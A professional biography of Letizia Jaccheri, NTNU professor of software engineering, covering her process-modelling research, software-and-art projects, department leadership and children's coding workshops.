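# Letizia Jaccheri: a professional biography

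## Studies in Italy and research on how software is made, 1988 to 1997

Maria Letizia Jaccheri, born in Pisa in 1965, is professor of software engineering at the Department of Computer Science of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim. Software engineering is the study and practice of building and maintaining software systematically, usually in teams. She first researched formal models of that work, in Italy and Norway, for most of the 1990s. Her research later moved to software in art, children who program and the shortage of women in computing.

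### Pisa, Trondheim and Turin

In *From programming a calculator to activist professor for gender equality* (Norwegian SciTech News, 2021), Jaccheri traces her interest in computers to her home town, where engineers built the first Italian computer, and to a mathematics teacher who taught her to program a TI-57 pocket calculator when she was sixteen. In 1988 she earned a laurea in computer science, equivalent to today's bachelor's and master's degrees combined, from the University of Pisa. Nearly half of her fellow students were women, and so were many of the younger professors.

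Jaccheri (2024), in *Curriculum Vitae*, lists a job as a software engineer at a Pisa company, spelled "Teciel SPA", from 1988 to 1990. Norwegian SciTech News, however, reports an exchange year in 1989, in the middle of that job, at NTH, the Trondheim technical college that became part of NTNU in 1996. The CV then has no entry until 1993, when she became a researcher at Politecnico di Torino, the technical university of Turin. She stayed until 1997 and, while in that post, completed her PhD in software engineering there in 1994.

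Her publications fill part of the gap, showing that by 1992 she had research partners in both Norway and Italy, whatever her formal position was. Her NTNU staff page, *Letizia Jaccheri*, lists three conference papers from that year on a Trondheim system called EPOS, all written with Reidar Conradi, a professor there. *Initial requirements for E3* (Jaccheri and Gai, 1992) presented the first plan for a system of her own. She wrote it with Silvano Gai, who later supervised a doctorate with her in Turin.

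### Why anyone would model a software process

A company that wants its programmers to work in a set way usually writes a manual. Manuals are long and often ambiguous, and no machine can check whether a project follows one. In the 1980s some researchers concluded that the work should instead be described in a formal language, as a computation is in a programming language. The American computer scientist Leon Osterweil gave the idea its slogan in the title of a 1987 paper, "Software processes are software too". He later complained that some readers thought he meant only that people should write code for processes, when programming also involves many steps other than coding.

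According to Fuggetta and Di Nitto's *Software Process* (2014), the languages that followed had to be precise enough for people to understand and analyse a process, and had to let a computer support the developers and managers carrying it out.

A software process model is an explicit description of the tasks, people, tools and documents involved in producing software, and of how they depend on each other. In a model of code review, for example, the task is for one programmer to read another's code. The inputs are the source code and the approved design, and the output is a list of defects. There are two roles, an author who answers questions and a reviewer who is responsible for the verdict. The review starts only after coding has ended, and testing starts only after the code has passed review. If the code fails, it goes back to its author.

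That description is a template that fits every review in the company. For a running project, the model also needs concrete entries, such as a particular reviewer, version 3 of the billing module, and the status "not yet begun". A program that holds both the template and these entries can notify the reviewer when the code is ready and keep the testing task closed until the review is over. Jaccheri and Conradi (1993), in *Techniques for Process Model Evolution in EPOS*, concede that part of the real working environment, such as human behaviour, will never fit into a computerised model.

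### EPOS and SPELL

EPOS was a program of this kind, storing a process model and using it to steer a project. Conradi and other colleagues had described it in print by 1991. Jaccheri worked on SPELL, the Software Process Evolutionary Language in which EPOS users wrote their models, and above all on what happens when a model has to change while people are working under it.

SPELL is object-oriented: a modeller defines classes, such as "coding" or "design document", and each new class inherits the properties of an older, more general one. A class of task specifies

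- the types of document that the task may take in and put out;
- a pool of possible subtasks;
- conditions that must hold before and after the task;
- a script to execute;
- the tool and the human role that carry it out.

Two programs use these definitions. The Planner starts from the output a large task should deliver and works backwards to build a network of subtasks. To get a tested billing module, for example, it would look for a task that produces one, find that testing needs reviewed code, then that a review needs code, and so on. The Execution Manager starts each task once its starting condition holds. When it reaches a task too large to execute directly, it calls the Planner again, so the plan is extended as the project proceeds.

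EPOS was built on a database that kept versions of everything, including the model itself. Most versioning systems of the time stored a tree of successive versions for each file. EPOS instead stored logical changes that a user could switch on or off, and a version was the combination of changes the user had selected.

Jaccheri and Conradi demonstrate how EPOS handles change on a test problem that an international workshop had set for systems of this type. A project's model allows programmers to start coding before anyone has approved the design. Management then changes the rule so that coding must wait for approval. A third program in EPOS, the PM Manager, checks the state of a coding task that already exists. If the task has not begun, the new rule applies to it. If it is running or has finished, the PM Manager checks whether the design has been approved and, if so, does nothing more. Otherwise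 EPOS opens a dialogue and proposes to restart the editing, compiling and testing tasks and to reset the output of editing and compiling. The user may accept or decline each proposal. Resetting could destroy days of work, so the designers had EPOS leave hand-written files intact, change only their recorded status and warn the person responsible.

The user could make the same change less disruptively by creating a new, stricter class of coding task beside the old one and moving selected tasks to it. Other projects could then continue as before, but any existing subclasses of the old class had to be copied under the new one.

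Unlike several rivals, EPOS made the rules for changing a model part of the model. These rules were also written in SPELL, and a user could change them in the same way as the rest of the model. Computer scientists call a language with this property reflective. Jaccheri and Conradi claimed to have combined reflection with the planner and the versioned database in a single architecture, but not to have invented the use of reflection for this purpose.

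The article's evidence of how well EPOS worked is a demonstration. The database took about 28,000 lines of C and the process tools another 7,000 of Prolog, and the team had tried the system on software with a few dozen modules. Work with three Norwegian software companies was only starting. By the article's own account, EPOS gave poor support for assessing or simulating a change before making it, even though its purpose was to manage change. It also had no connection to project-management tools and kept no history of the changes made to a model.

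### E3, a language for reading as well as running

E3 (Environment for Experimenting and Evolving software processes) was Jaccheri's own project, and it reversed the priorities of EPOS. *Eliciting Software Process Models with the E3 Language* (Jaccheri, Picco and Lago, 1998), its principal journal article, runs to 43 pages in *ACM Transactions on Software Engineering and Methodology*. Her co-authors, Gian Pietro Picco and Patricia Lago, had both been doctoral students in Turin. Three years earlier, in *Software Process Model Specification*, Baldi and Jaccheri had set out the language and tried it on a real company. They argued that the field had put its effort into a single language that could do everything, and that people should understand a process and be able to discuss it before they automate a poor one.

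A modeller has four basic classes, Task, Role, Data and Tool, connected by a handful of relations, each with its own graphic symbol. In the code review, "responsible" links the review to the reviewer. "Input" and "output" link it to the code and the list of defects, and also identify the tool that handles them. "Subtask" places the review inside a larger task, such as building a module. "Preorder" makes the review wait until coding has terminated. "Feedback" restarts coding if the review terminates in failure, provided that the tasks before coding are complete.

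Users can add their own relations by specialising these, provided the additions are consistent with the originals. If a relation R links classes A₁ to Aₘ, a special case of R must link, in each of the m places, either the same class or one that inherits from it. A company could therefore define "signs off" as a special case of "responsible" and let it join a code review to a senior developer, but not to a document. Breaches of such rules can be found by inspecting the model, much as a compiler catches a number used in place of a word.

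Large models are hard to read in any notation, so E3 splits them into four views. One shows a single task with its documents, tools and responsible role. Another shows the order of the tasks at one level of detail and hides the levels below. A third shows which classes inherit from which, and the fourth lets the user draw relations of any permitted kind.

Elicitation, a term in the title of the 1998 article, means getting a description of a process from documents and from people who know it. In the case Baldi and Jaccheri report, the source was the process manual of the truck maker Fiat Iveco, 175 pages of continuous text. The modellers sorted what it described into tasks, roles, data and tools, then stated how these depended on one another. The resulting model had about 200 classes and relations. At the top level were ten phases in strict sequence, with no feedback from later phases to earlier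 ones. Each phase consisted of production followed by checking, a pattern the modellers had to define only once because all ten phases inherited it.

The ban on feedback stands out in the diagram, and a reader of the manual could easily miss it. This is the chapter's best argument for E3, but it rests on one example, and Baldi and Jaccheri did not test whether anyone at Iveco understood the process better from the model than from the manual.

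After Jaccheri moved to Norway, she and her colleague Tor Stålhane ran a controlled comparison of E3 and IDEF0, a standard notation that draws activities as boxes joined by arrows. They reported it in *Evaluation of the E3 Process Modelling Language and Tool* (Jaccheri and Stålhane, 2001). The participants were forty students on a course in software process improvement. Jaccheri and Stålhane expected them to have fewer problems building models with E3, and the results supported this. The finding is limited because the participants were students, they built models but did not use them to run a project, and one of the two experimenters had designed E3.

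### Doubts from within the field

By then the people who built such systems had begun to question them. In 1998 Conradi, Jaccheri and Alfonso Fuggetta, of Politecnico di Milano, presented "Six theses on software process research" at the European Workshop on Software Process Technology. DBLP, the computer science bibliography, lists it as a five-page position paper. It is easy to confuse with *Improving software process improvement*, a later article by Conradi and Fuggetta (2002), which has six theses of its own about how companies try to raise the quality of their processes.

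Two years after the workshop, Fuggetta (2000) gave a harsher verdict under his own name in *Software Process*. He argued that modelling languages were often too complex to describe a process effectively, that the technology built on them was intrusive, and that researchers sometimes tried to support work that no system could support. He also questioned the field's premise that a better process yields a better product. He put Motorola at the top of a well-known five-level scale of process maturity and Nokia at the bottom, and asked whether customers could tell the difference. He labelled all this as personal opinion and meant it to provoke. But he had not softened by 2014, when Fuggetta and Di Nitto wrote that the process languages had "missed the point". According to them, researchers had largely stopped trying to execute models of whole projects and had turned to how people and organisations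 behave, because full automation works only for limited parts of a project, such as testing and packaging.

Much of this criticism applies to EPOS, an elaborate system whose published trials were small. It applies less to the EPOS database, which handled configuration management, the tracking of versions and changes. Fuggetta gave configuration management as his example of process technology that works, although Jaccheri and Conradi had called their own versioning method promising but unproven. The charge of premature automation does not apply to E3, because its designers had made the same complaint in 1995. An experiment with students cannot show whether E3 was simple enough for working programmers.

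### Lago and Picco

Jaccheri also supervised her first doctoral students during her years in Turin. She writes in her CV that she began supervising Lago and Picco as soon as she had finished her PhD. NTNU lists her as co-supervisor of Lago, with Silvano Gai, from 1993 to 1997, and has no entry for Picco. If those years are right, she began supervising Lago before receiving her own doctorate in 1994.

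Both students became professors. Lago went to the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, where she works on software architecture and sustainability. In 2022, according to her research group, the S2 Group, NTNU's board decided to make her an honorary doctor for her contributions to digital transformation and more sustainable software. Her first joint paper with Jaccheri on NTNU's list applies process modelling to a university course. It dates from 1997, the year Jaccheri left Turin for a permanent post in Trondheim.

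## Teaching, open source and art at NTNU, 1997 to 2012

Jaccheri's permanent post in Trondheim was an associate professorship in computer science. She became a full professor in 2002, was also a part-time adjunct professor at the University of Oslo from 2007 to 2009, and led NTNU's software engineering group from 2010 to 2013. In these years she moved from research on modelling languages to studying people as they developed software. Many of these people were students, and some worked with artists.

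### Courses as places to do research

She had already tried running a course as an experiment in Italy. *Modeling and measuring a software engineering course software process* (Ambriola and Jaccheri, 1995) describes teaching in Pisa and Turin where students followed a process model that also specified what to measure.

In 1997 Jaccheri and her colleagues redesigned a fourth-year NTNU course on software quality and process improvement. The old lectures had drawn mainly on North American examples and gave students only a superficial knowledge of the subject, according to Dingsøyr, Jaccheri and Wang (1999). In early 1998 three companies, Telenor Novit, Statoil and Ericsson, came to the lecture hall. Each was asked the same four questions: why process improvement mattered to it, which processes it had, what it was doing to improve them, and how improvement related to software quality. Ten groups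 of students wrote up each visit, compared it with the textbook and prepared a talk. The teacher then picked two groups at random to present.

Students rated the course 6.5 on average on a nine-point scale, and gave the lowest mark, 5.6, to their own effort. The average exam grade was the best in five years, and nobody failed or earned the top grade. Results from one class are not enough to show that the company visits caused the improvement. The teachers found the presentations superficial and wanted students to take more interest in each other's talks. They planned to invite people from a single company next time and to begin with one of its software systems.

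Other courses in the department already had students build software for companies that acted as customers. NTNU's Customer Driven Project, TDT4290, is such a course for fourth-year students, and Jaccheri was responsible for it in 2018. On its *TDT4290 Customer Driven Project (KPRO)* page, NTNU asked that year's customers to describe a task in half a page to a page. A team of about six students would then work on the task for twelve weeks. According to NTNU's *Customer Driven Project*, each team must cover preliminary study, requirements, design, implementation and evaluation. The team meets a supervisor every week and ends by demonstrating a running system to the customer, who should expect to spend about four half-days in meetings. The customer gets a prototype, since the course puts most weight on the early stages and on management.

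Such a course gives a researcher a dozen or more teams working on different problems to the same timetable. Jaccheri later studied the share of women in customer-driven projects.

### Students as stand-ins for professionals

Jaccheri had tested E3 on students, who have less experience than professionals and often work on toy problems. Some reviewers reject any study with student subjects for these reasons. That rule would exclude most of the field's experiments. Of 113 controlled experiments published between 1993 and 2002, 82 had only students as subjects and 21 had only professionals.

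Carver, Jaccheri and colleagues quote these figures in *A checklist for integrating student empirical studies with research and teaching goals* (2009; in print 2010). They defend studies with students partly by arguing that professionals present the same difficulty, because programmers at one company may not resemble those at another. They also cite research that found only small differences between graduate students and professionals, but significant differences between graduate students and undergraduates. They add that students can work on a project for weeks, whereas researchers can usually pay professionals only for short tasks.

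This defence is strongest when the research question suits students. They are the right subjects for a study of how novices learn a tool, and adequate for testing whether a new technique is workable at all. If a technique that should reduce effort greatly increases it for students, a researcher would be wise to find out why before taking it to a company.

The checklist has ten items, spread over the life of a course:

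| When | What the researcher and the teacher should do |
|---|---|
| Before the course begins | Fit the study to the course's topics; fit it to the timetable; reuse existing materials and tools where they suit; write a protocol and have it reviewed |
| As soon as it begins | Obtain the students' permission; tell them what to expect in work, time and grading |
| When the study begins | Record the circumstances in detail; control and monitor the experimental variables |
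| When the study is over | Discuss the results with the students; assemble a package of materials so that others can repeat the study |

Several of these items deal with conflicts between research and teaching, which are awkward because the researcher and the teacher are often the same person. Suppose half a class inspects code with a new method and half with an old one. The researcher wants to keep the groups apart, but the teacher owes both the same education, so each group should learn the other method afterwards. Grades should depend on how well students follow the method and describe the defects they find. Grading by the number of defects would lead students to report things that are not defects. The researcher should not announce which method is being tested, because students may put more effort into the one they think the researcher favours.

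Carver and colleagues describe, as an example, an experiment in a software architecture course, in which Jaccheri took part. Students changed a program that followed one of two designs, and the researchers compared how long the changes took and how correct they were. Afterwards, two-thirds of the students called the study relevant to the course, and 60% agreed that courses should include such studies.

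This is a lenient test of the checklist. The experiment repeated an earlier one, so the researchers wrote no new protocol and already had materials. They also treated attendance as consent, although the checklist calls for a consent form. Versions of the checklist had supported 20 other studies in an American supercomputing programme, but Carver and colleagues could not yet quantify the benefit.

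### Components and open source

Jaccheri also studied software that developers obtain from others. NTNU lists a 2003 paper in which she, Marco Torchiano and four others proposed a way to characterise ready-made commercial components and assessed it empirically. Buyers who cannot see a component's code need a description of this kind to compare it with alternatives.

Jaccheri turned to open source software, whose code anyone may read and change under a published licence. Her 2007 papers with Thomas Østerlie include a critical review of earlier research on open source and a case study of changing a large system, which they treat as a matter of balancing technical and community interests. Another 2007 paper presents open source as an opportunity for both teaching and empirical research. Open source soon became central to her work with artists too.

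### SArt

SArt was the software engineering group's project on artworks that depend on software. Jaccheri (2009) described its first three years in *A dialog about art with software engineering words*, a talk she gave as a visiting scholar in Sydney. By then, SArt had produced ten papers and four master's theses. It had also taken part in three art projects and was responsible for one, the Open Wall.

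Her main collaborators were Anna Trifonova and Salah Uddin Ahmed, who wrote his doctoral thesis on the subject. In *Conceptual Framework for the Intersection of Software and Art*, Ahmed, Jaccheri and colleagues sorted the literature under four headings: who takes part, why, where, and with what tools. In Sydney, Jaccheri described the Open Wall in much the same way. The participants included an architect, an artistic adviser, hardware engineers and students. The researchers wanted to think about copyright and authorship, while the students were there to learn to cooperate. The four headings help people from different fields describe a project to each other, but they can't be used to predict whether it will succeed.

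In *Software Engineering Issues in Interactive Installation Art*, Trifonova and Jaccheri drew more practical advice from 12 papers about 23 installations. Engineers like a client to settle the requirements early and not change them. Artists often find out what they want by trying things, sometimes until the very end, but the opening date is fixed. One answer is to build a prototype, show it to the artist, and rebuild it until the artist is satisfied.

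Repeated rebuilding can leave a program without a coherent structure, so some engineers separate the interaction code from the core. Others give the artist a tool of their own. For one outdoor installation, an engineer wrote a simulator with its own programming language so that the artist could experiment with the design.

Trifonova and Jaccheri also recommend early trials with the public. In an installation by Jennifer Steinkamp, children started playing immediately, as she had hoped, but adults analysed the work. She noticed this only after the exhibition opened.

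### The Open Wall

In 2005 a group of architecture students wanted a façade of lights for an experimental house in Trondheim and asked Jaccheri's department for help. The resulting wall is 4.8 metres wide and 1.8 metres high, with 2,400 orange LEDs on 96 circuit boards. Each board has 25 lights, which can shine at 99 intensities, and its own microprocessor, power supply and network connection. Switches connect the boards to a main controller. The lights form a picture 80 dots wide and 30 high. Users could upload pictures and view the wall's content through a web browser.

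The students had planned for the house to last a year. When it came down, the department took over the components. In 2007 a master's student turned the software into an open source project under the BSD licence, which lets anyone reuse code on few conditions. In January 2008 three groups of master's students rebuilt the wall and wrote the missing software during a three-week course.

The wall had moved from a public place to a departmental meeting room, and in her article on it for *ERCIM News*, Jaccheri worried that the move might have turned it from a work of art into a prototype or a tool. She reported no breakdowns.

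Writing about her impressions from running the project, Jaccheri says that engineers found inspiration in working with artists, and that artists could explore what the technology made possible. She also noticed that ageing components frustrate engineers, but the students and artists who chose the wall did not ask how old its parts were, because they liked the unusual way it combined them.

Jaccheri considered it new that anyone could change the software as well as the pictures. A competition in autumn 2008 did little to test this. *Call for premiered art competition* (Gangvik, 2008) offered a first prize of €2,000 and named a jury of five that included Jaccheri. Entrants had to send a short description and some technical information, but no working software, and their ideas did not have to fit the existing wall. The competition drew twenty international contributors.

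### Sonic Onyx

Sonic Onyx is a sound sculpture by the artist Samir M'kadmi. The municipality of Trondheim commissioned it to stand in front of a secondary school. It is about four metres high and has fourteen metal arms around a central sphere. Seven of the arms hold loudspeakers, and the designers put a subwoofer in the ground at the centre.

A passer-by could send the sculpture a text, picture or sound from a phone over Bluetooth. A receiver in the sphere passed the file to a computer in the school building, where a 265-line Python program called Spamalot converted it and used a set of 37 small routines in Pure Data, a graphical programming language for music. The program turned text into audio and used the colours of a picture to control the reverberation and pitch of an existing recording. If the file was a sound, the program altered it with a routine chosen at random. The loudspeakers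 then played the result, which the sender would not recognise. When nobody sent anything, the sculpture played music stored on the computer.

Five bachelor's students at a Trondheim college wrote the software in six months, with advice from NTNU's media laboratory. It was their first art project and M'kadmi's first time working with student developers. He lived in another town and joined meetings only when the students had something significant to ask him. *Sonic Onyx* (Ahmed, Jaccheri and M'kadmi, 2010), which the artist co-wrote, describes the collaboration as very good.

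Even so, the students never completed the welcome message for nearby phones, and the website lacked the planned remote control of the music. M'kadmi disliked the website's design and did not use it. Then the manufacture of the arms fell behind schedule. The students had a course to complete and no contract, so they left without installing and testing the system on site, which M'kadmi had expected them to do.

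Once in use, the sculpture developed hardware and configuration faults that nobody was responsible for fixing. Pupils destroyed the subwoofer despite its protective cover. Users' comments also raised the question of how loudly and at what hours a sculpture in a residential area should play.

The main lesson for the artist was to raise the question of how the work will be maintained and upgraded after delivery, because a sponsor used to ordinary sculpture may not think of it. Regular backups also matter, because an artist who keeps experimenting with the system needs a working version to return to. The students had a client who worked out the requirements by exploring what the software could do.

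### General advice from a few cases

The history of Sonic Onyx fits Trifonova and Jaccheri's (2008) observation that people who make interactive installations often underestimate testing and maintenance. A single case can show how this neglect causes trouble, but not how common the neglect is or whether it has anything to do with art. The students left early because of their course, which could happen in any student project done for a customer.

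The review of 23 installations also relies heavily on a few papers. Two of its 12 papers supply 12 of the installations, and the evidence that artists' requirements keep changing comes mainly from three papers. Ahmed (2011), whose thesis identifies what makes such projects succeed or fail, relied on two literature reviews and a case study. This evidence supports a list of matters to settle in advance, such as who will install the work and who will repair it, but is too limited to show that one development method suits artists better than another.

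Jaccheri planned to add cases through a successor project, Arte in Piazza, in which four artists would each spend six months working with researchers and software engineers. She estimated that it had a 10% chance of winning a grant of 12.5 million kroner. She and her colleagues later also used interactive art in the programming workshops they ran for schools.

Baudry, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025) have since collected data more systematically. In *Myriad People*, they assembled a dataset of the open source projects behind new media installations and the people who contributed to them. They observe that artworks rarely credit all these developers, which is relevant to the questions Jaccheri asked about the authorship of the Open Wall.

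### Two popular books

Jaccheri began writing for general readers before SArt. The Italian publisher Mondadori published *Cuore&Computer* ("Heart & Computer") in 2004, and the Norwegian academic press Tapir published *Kjærlighet og computer* ("Love and Computer") in 2006. NTNU classes both as popular science. Her faculty named her its communicator of the year in 2006.

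## Head of department and research on children who program, 2013 to 2019

Jaccheri headed NTNU's Department of Computer Science from 2013 to 2017. Jaccheri says the department had no more than 250 employees and 2,500 students, with a yearly budget of 30 million euros. Its degree programmes attracted about 1,000 students a year, from more than 30 countries.

NTNU's *Faglig organisering* (2016), a paper on reorganisation that the rector sent to the university's board, describes what a department head does. The faculty hires the head for a fixed four-year term, the same length as Jaccheri's headship. The head runs the department day to day, sits in the dean's management group and divides resources among the courses. Faculties, not departments, own the degree programmes, so a head has to consult the dean and the programme leaders about teaching. In 2016 NTNU's departments had no formal level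 of organisation below them, however many people they employed.

### The merger of 2016

On 1 January 2016 NTNU merged with the university colleges of Ålesund, Gjøvik and Sør-Trøndelag, according to *Er NTNU på rett vei?*, an evaluation of the merger (Borlaug, Tellmann et al., 2018). The colleges brought many vocational degrees in engineering, health, teaching and business. NTNU then had to decide which faculties and departments their staff would join, and it redrew some of the boundaries between its existing units at the same time.

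In a 2016 article listed by NTNU, Jaccheri and six others argued publicly about the university's faculties. The signatories included Geir Egil Øien, who became dean of the new technology faculty. The article's title called for engineering cybernetics (the study of automatic control) and electric power engineering to be grouped with the university's other ICT and electrical subjects. NTNU's plans of June 2016 put both in the new Faculty of Information Technology and Electrical Engineering, beside computer science. This was the arrangement the signatories wanted, but it is not known whether their article influenced it.

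The make-up of the computer science department was more contentious. According to the annex to NTNU's *Faglig organisering*, the group preparing the new faculty split over it. The majority, which included the dean, wanted to combine the existing department, the computing staff from Gjøvik and the college department of informatics and e-learning in Trondheim. The combined department would have 162 full-time equivalents, 89 of them in teaching and research. The minority wanted to keep the college department separate, with 38 full-time equivalents, leaving 124 in the main department. As the Gjøvik group had 15, the existing department must have had about 109, so the majority's plan would enlarge it by about half.

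The majority argued that research and vocational teaching would benefit each other only if the people doing them worked in the same department. A larger department would also have several sources of income and could better survive losing one. The minority replied that, for people who train engineers for practice, "academic belonging" meant belonging to the staff who taught a degree together in one place. They added that students needed an identifiable unit responsible for their degree, and that there were other ways to cooperate across the old boundaries.

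NTNU chose the larger department and was due to reorganise from 2017, so Jaccheri can only have led the enlarged department briefly. Her maximum of 250 employees is not directly comparable with the plan's 162, which is in full-time equivalents and based on 2015 figures. The department kept growing after she left, and according to NTNU's *Organisational development*, it later had more than 300 employees in six units of very unequal size.

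Some of the minority's worries proved justified. A later head, Heri Ramampiaro, brought in the consultancy Deloitte, which interviewed staff and surveyed them in August 2022. Deloitte's *Organisasjonsgjennomgang* describes staff as generally content but still identifying with "old NTNU", "old HiST" (the Trondheim college) or Gjøvik. More than three-quarters of respondents thought a common identity important, but fewer than one in five agreed that the department had a common culture. Twelve percent said the integration had succeeded, 28% said it had not, and about half took no position.

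Deloitte concluded that the department had made choices that eased the merger at the expense of integration. Some of those choices may date from Jaccheri's headship, but the survey is a poor measure of how she led, because she had left the post five years earlier, more than half of the respondents had worked in the department for five years or less, and Deloitte found the same neglect of integration across NTNU.

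### The AI laboratory

In her CV, Jaccheri calls herself one of the main actors in establishing the Norwegian Open AI Lab. The partners' accounts show that the laboratory was set up in two stages, and she was head of department only during the first.

Telenor, Norway's largest telecommunications company, announced the initiative in 2016 together with NTNU and the research organisation SINTEF. The Telenor-NTNU AI-Lab opened in Trondheim on 8 March 2017, according to the press release *NTNU, Telenor and SINTEF open Norway’s new powerhouse for artificial intelligence* (TelecomTV, 2017). SINTEF reported that Telenor paid 50 million kroner. NTNU supplied researchers, infrastructure and technical help, and SINTEF was to put the results into practical use.

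*NTNU-Telenor AI Lab*, an undated set of slides by Bach and Ruocco, lists the people who governed the lab. NTNU's rector and Telenor's chief executive were on the executive board. Jaccheri, as head of department, appears to have sat on the steering committee below it, with two other NTNU academics and three Telenor managers. Ramampiaro and a Telenor researcher coordinated the work. The plan was to hire a professor of AI, two postdoctoral researchers and two doctoral students, and to give researchers access to real problems and data sets from industry. Telenor's topics included personalised services and "smart" networks.

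The second stage came in August 2018, when the founders invited other companies to join what they now called the Norwegian Open AI Lab. Advanced Television's *Norwegian businesses form Open AI Lab* (2018) names the bank DNB, the energy company Equinor, DNV GL and the Kongsberg Group as additional partners. The lab had 12 partners by the end of 2020, according to Telenor's *Top 10 signs that Norway's Open AI Lab has lived up to expectations*.

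This supports part of Jaccheri's claim. She was one of several people from NTNU and Telenor who had a formal role in running the first laboratory, and she held that role because of her post. By the time the laboratory took its present name, she was no longer head of department.

### The Reply board and the return to research

According to her CV, Jaccheri was also an independent director of Reply, an Italian IT company, from 2015 to 2018. An independent director sits on the board but has no management job in the company, and no business or family ties close enough to sway her judgement. She votes on strategy, accounts and large transactions like any other director, but her particular task is to scrutinise the managers and controlling owners on behalf of the other shareholders. The CV lists Reply as having about 15,000 employees, which was its size in 2024, not when Jaccheri served. She also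 lists Reply among the main companies in her research group's network.

Jaccheri returned to teaching and research in 2017 and joined the board of her faculty, serving until 2021. From 2016 to 2019 she was responsible for NTNU's part in SOCRATIC, a two-million-euro EU project on a digital platform where people could work together on social problems. Her colleagues on the project included Ilias Pappas and Simone Mora, two postdoctoral researchers she supervised. She also published on software start-ups with Anh Nguyen Duc and others. She had begun her work with children before all of this and continued it while she was head of department.

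### A day at Kodeløypa

Kodeløypa ("the code trail") is NTNU's programme of workshops in which school pupils visit the university and learn to program. Jaccheri established it in 2014 according to one passage of her CV, but another passage describes weekly visits by pupils "since early 2010".

Kodeløypa probably grew out of looser events. At a Researchers' Night in 2009, Jaccheri used a poster to ask visitors whether they would like to make a digital artwork. In 2010, at an event to recruit girls to computer science, she showed them a coat that she had connected to sensors and an Arduino, a small, cheap circuit board that a beginner can program. Norwegian SciTech News published a photograph of the event. By 2013 she was writing about what she and her colleagues had learned from teaching computing to young children in Norway through creative work. If so, these efforts became a regular programme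 under the name Kodeløypa in 2014.

The one-day programme is for lower secondary pupils aged about 13 to 16. Its booklets and guide for organisers describe how the work proceeds.

1. The pupils meet the robots. Kodeløypa's *Startguide*, written for people who want to run the programme themselves, explains the components, includes a shopping list and describes how to collect used materials and build robots from them.
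2. They learn to program in Scratch, a free visual language in which the user joins coloured blocks instead of typing commands. The colour of a block shows what kind of command it is. Kodeløypa's *Programmering av roboter* has them drag blocks into a script area, with one task on each page. Pupils should finish a task before turning the page, and may ask for help.
3. They control a robot from the computer. A version of the language called Scratch for Arduino passes commands to the robot's circuit board. To make a robot move when someone covers its light sensor, for example, a pupil could combine a block that reads the sensor, one that tests whether the reading is low, and one that starts a motor.
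4. They make a game. In Kodeløypa's *Programmering av spill*, pupils choose figures and program how each should behave, watching the result in another part of the same window.
5. They can continue at home. Scratch runs in a web browser, and a pupil who creates an account can go on working on the game.

Blocks prevent the misspelt commands and missing brackets that stop a typed program from running. Beginners can still put the steps in the wrong order, but they learn more from that mistake. The robots link the workshops to Jaccheri's earlier art installations because the pupils' code moves a handmade object. Jaccheri says schools, museums and art centres have begun to copy the format.

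### Studying the children

Her main partner in this research was Michail Giannakos, who joined her as a postdoctoral researcher in 2012 and later became a full professor at NTNU. From 2015 to 2019 they supervised Sofia Papavlasopoulou's doctoral work on creativity. Together they published on teenagers' attitudes to programming, their performance and differences between girls and boys.

Besides asking children what they thought, they studied how the children worked and what they made. In 2017 they used eye-tracking, which records where on the screen a person is looking, to compare younger children with teenagers as they coded. In 2018 they analysed children's Scratch projects to find out what the children could do. Both kinds of evidence can be hard to interpret. A child may look at a block for a long time out of interest or confusion, and a working game may reflect an assistant's help more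 than the child's own ability.

*From players to makers*, which Giannakos and Jaccheri published in the *International Journal of Child-Computer Interaction* in 2018, examines the factors that affect creative game development. They had been working on the question since at least 2013, when they asked what motivates children to create digital objects and, with Sandro Morasca, studied the behaviour of people making game prototypes. Organisers can use such research to decide what to change. If children give up because they feel they have lost control of the task, breaking it into smaller steps will help more than making the robot funnier. The direction of cause and effect is hard to establish, because children who enjoy making a game may do better at it, but doing well is also enjoyable.

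Papavlasopoulou, Giannakos and Jaccheri took a different approach in their 2019 article in *Computers in Human Behavior*, using design-based research to explore how children experience coding activities. In this method, researchers plan an activity from a theory of learning, run it with learners, study what happens, then revise it and run it again. Their theory was constructionism, developed by the mathematician Seymour Papert, which holds that people learn particularly well when they are making something they can show to others, such as a game. Repeated revision suits a programme like Kodeløypa because each group of pupils can benefit from what the organisers learned from the last. It is less good at isolating causes, because organisers who change the instructions, the group size and the robots between rounds cannot tell which change made the difference.

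A one-day workshop can show whether pupils enjoy programming, can finish a simple program and say they want to do more. If they answer the same questions before and after, it can also show whether their attitudes changed over the day. But they give their final answers at the end of an unusual day away from school, often in front of the organizers, and their enthusiasm can fade within weeks.

Even if pupils stayed enthusiastic, that would not show that the workshop affects what they go on to study. Lower secondary pupils are at least three years from choosing a degree, and in that time parents, friends, grades and teachers can all influence the choice. To measure the workshop's effect, researchers would need to follow the pupils for years and compare them with similar pupils who never attended. If more schools apply than there are places, NTNU could assign the places by lottery and later compare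 how many pupils from the schools that did and did not get places applied to study computing.

Teachers can provide some evidence of what happens after the visit because they see the pupils again in class. *Understanding coding activities for teens* (2020), by Quayyum, Bueie and colleagues, reports a study of Kodeløypa with 13 teachers. Thirteen teachers are enough to collect ideas for improving the workshops, but too few to estimate the workshops' effect on pupils.

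Jaccheri, Giannakos and Pappas also carried out several studies of why university students stay in computing or drop out. These students had already chosen the subject, so the studies deal with keeping people in it rather than attracting them.

### Tappetina and software for people with disabilities

Jaccheri published *The Little Doormaid: Tappetina* in 2016 through CreateSpace, a self-publishing service. The heroine's name seems to play on *tappetino*, Italian for a small mat. In 2017 she reviewed the literature to prepare for a video game based on the story, with mentoring, social innovation and technology as its themes.

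Javier Gomez Escribano, who joined her as a postdoctoral researcher in 2018, helped turn the story into games. Jaccheri, Gomez Escribano and Sindre Berntsen Skarås described an "empathy game" in which players tell a story together and try to understand the characters' emotions. They called the whole project an ecosystem of art, software and research. A 2019 article in *Entertainment Computing*, with Gomez Escribano as first author, presents the Tappetina game as digital storytelling for good. Entertainment computing, the study of games and other software that people use for pleasure, was by then an established part of Jaccheri's career. She was introduced at ICSE 2019, a software engineering conference, as vice president since 2012 of the entertainment computing committee of IFIP, an international federation of computing societies. She had also chaired IFIP's 2015 conference on the subject.

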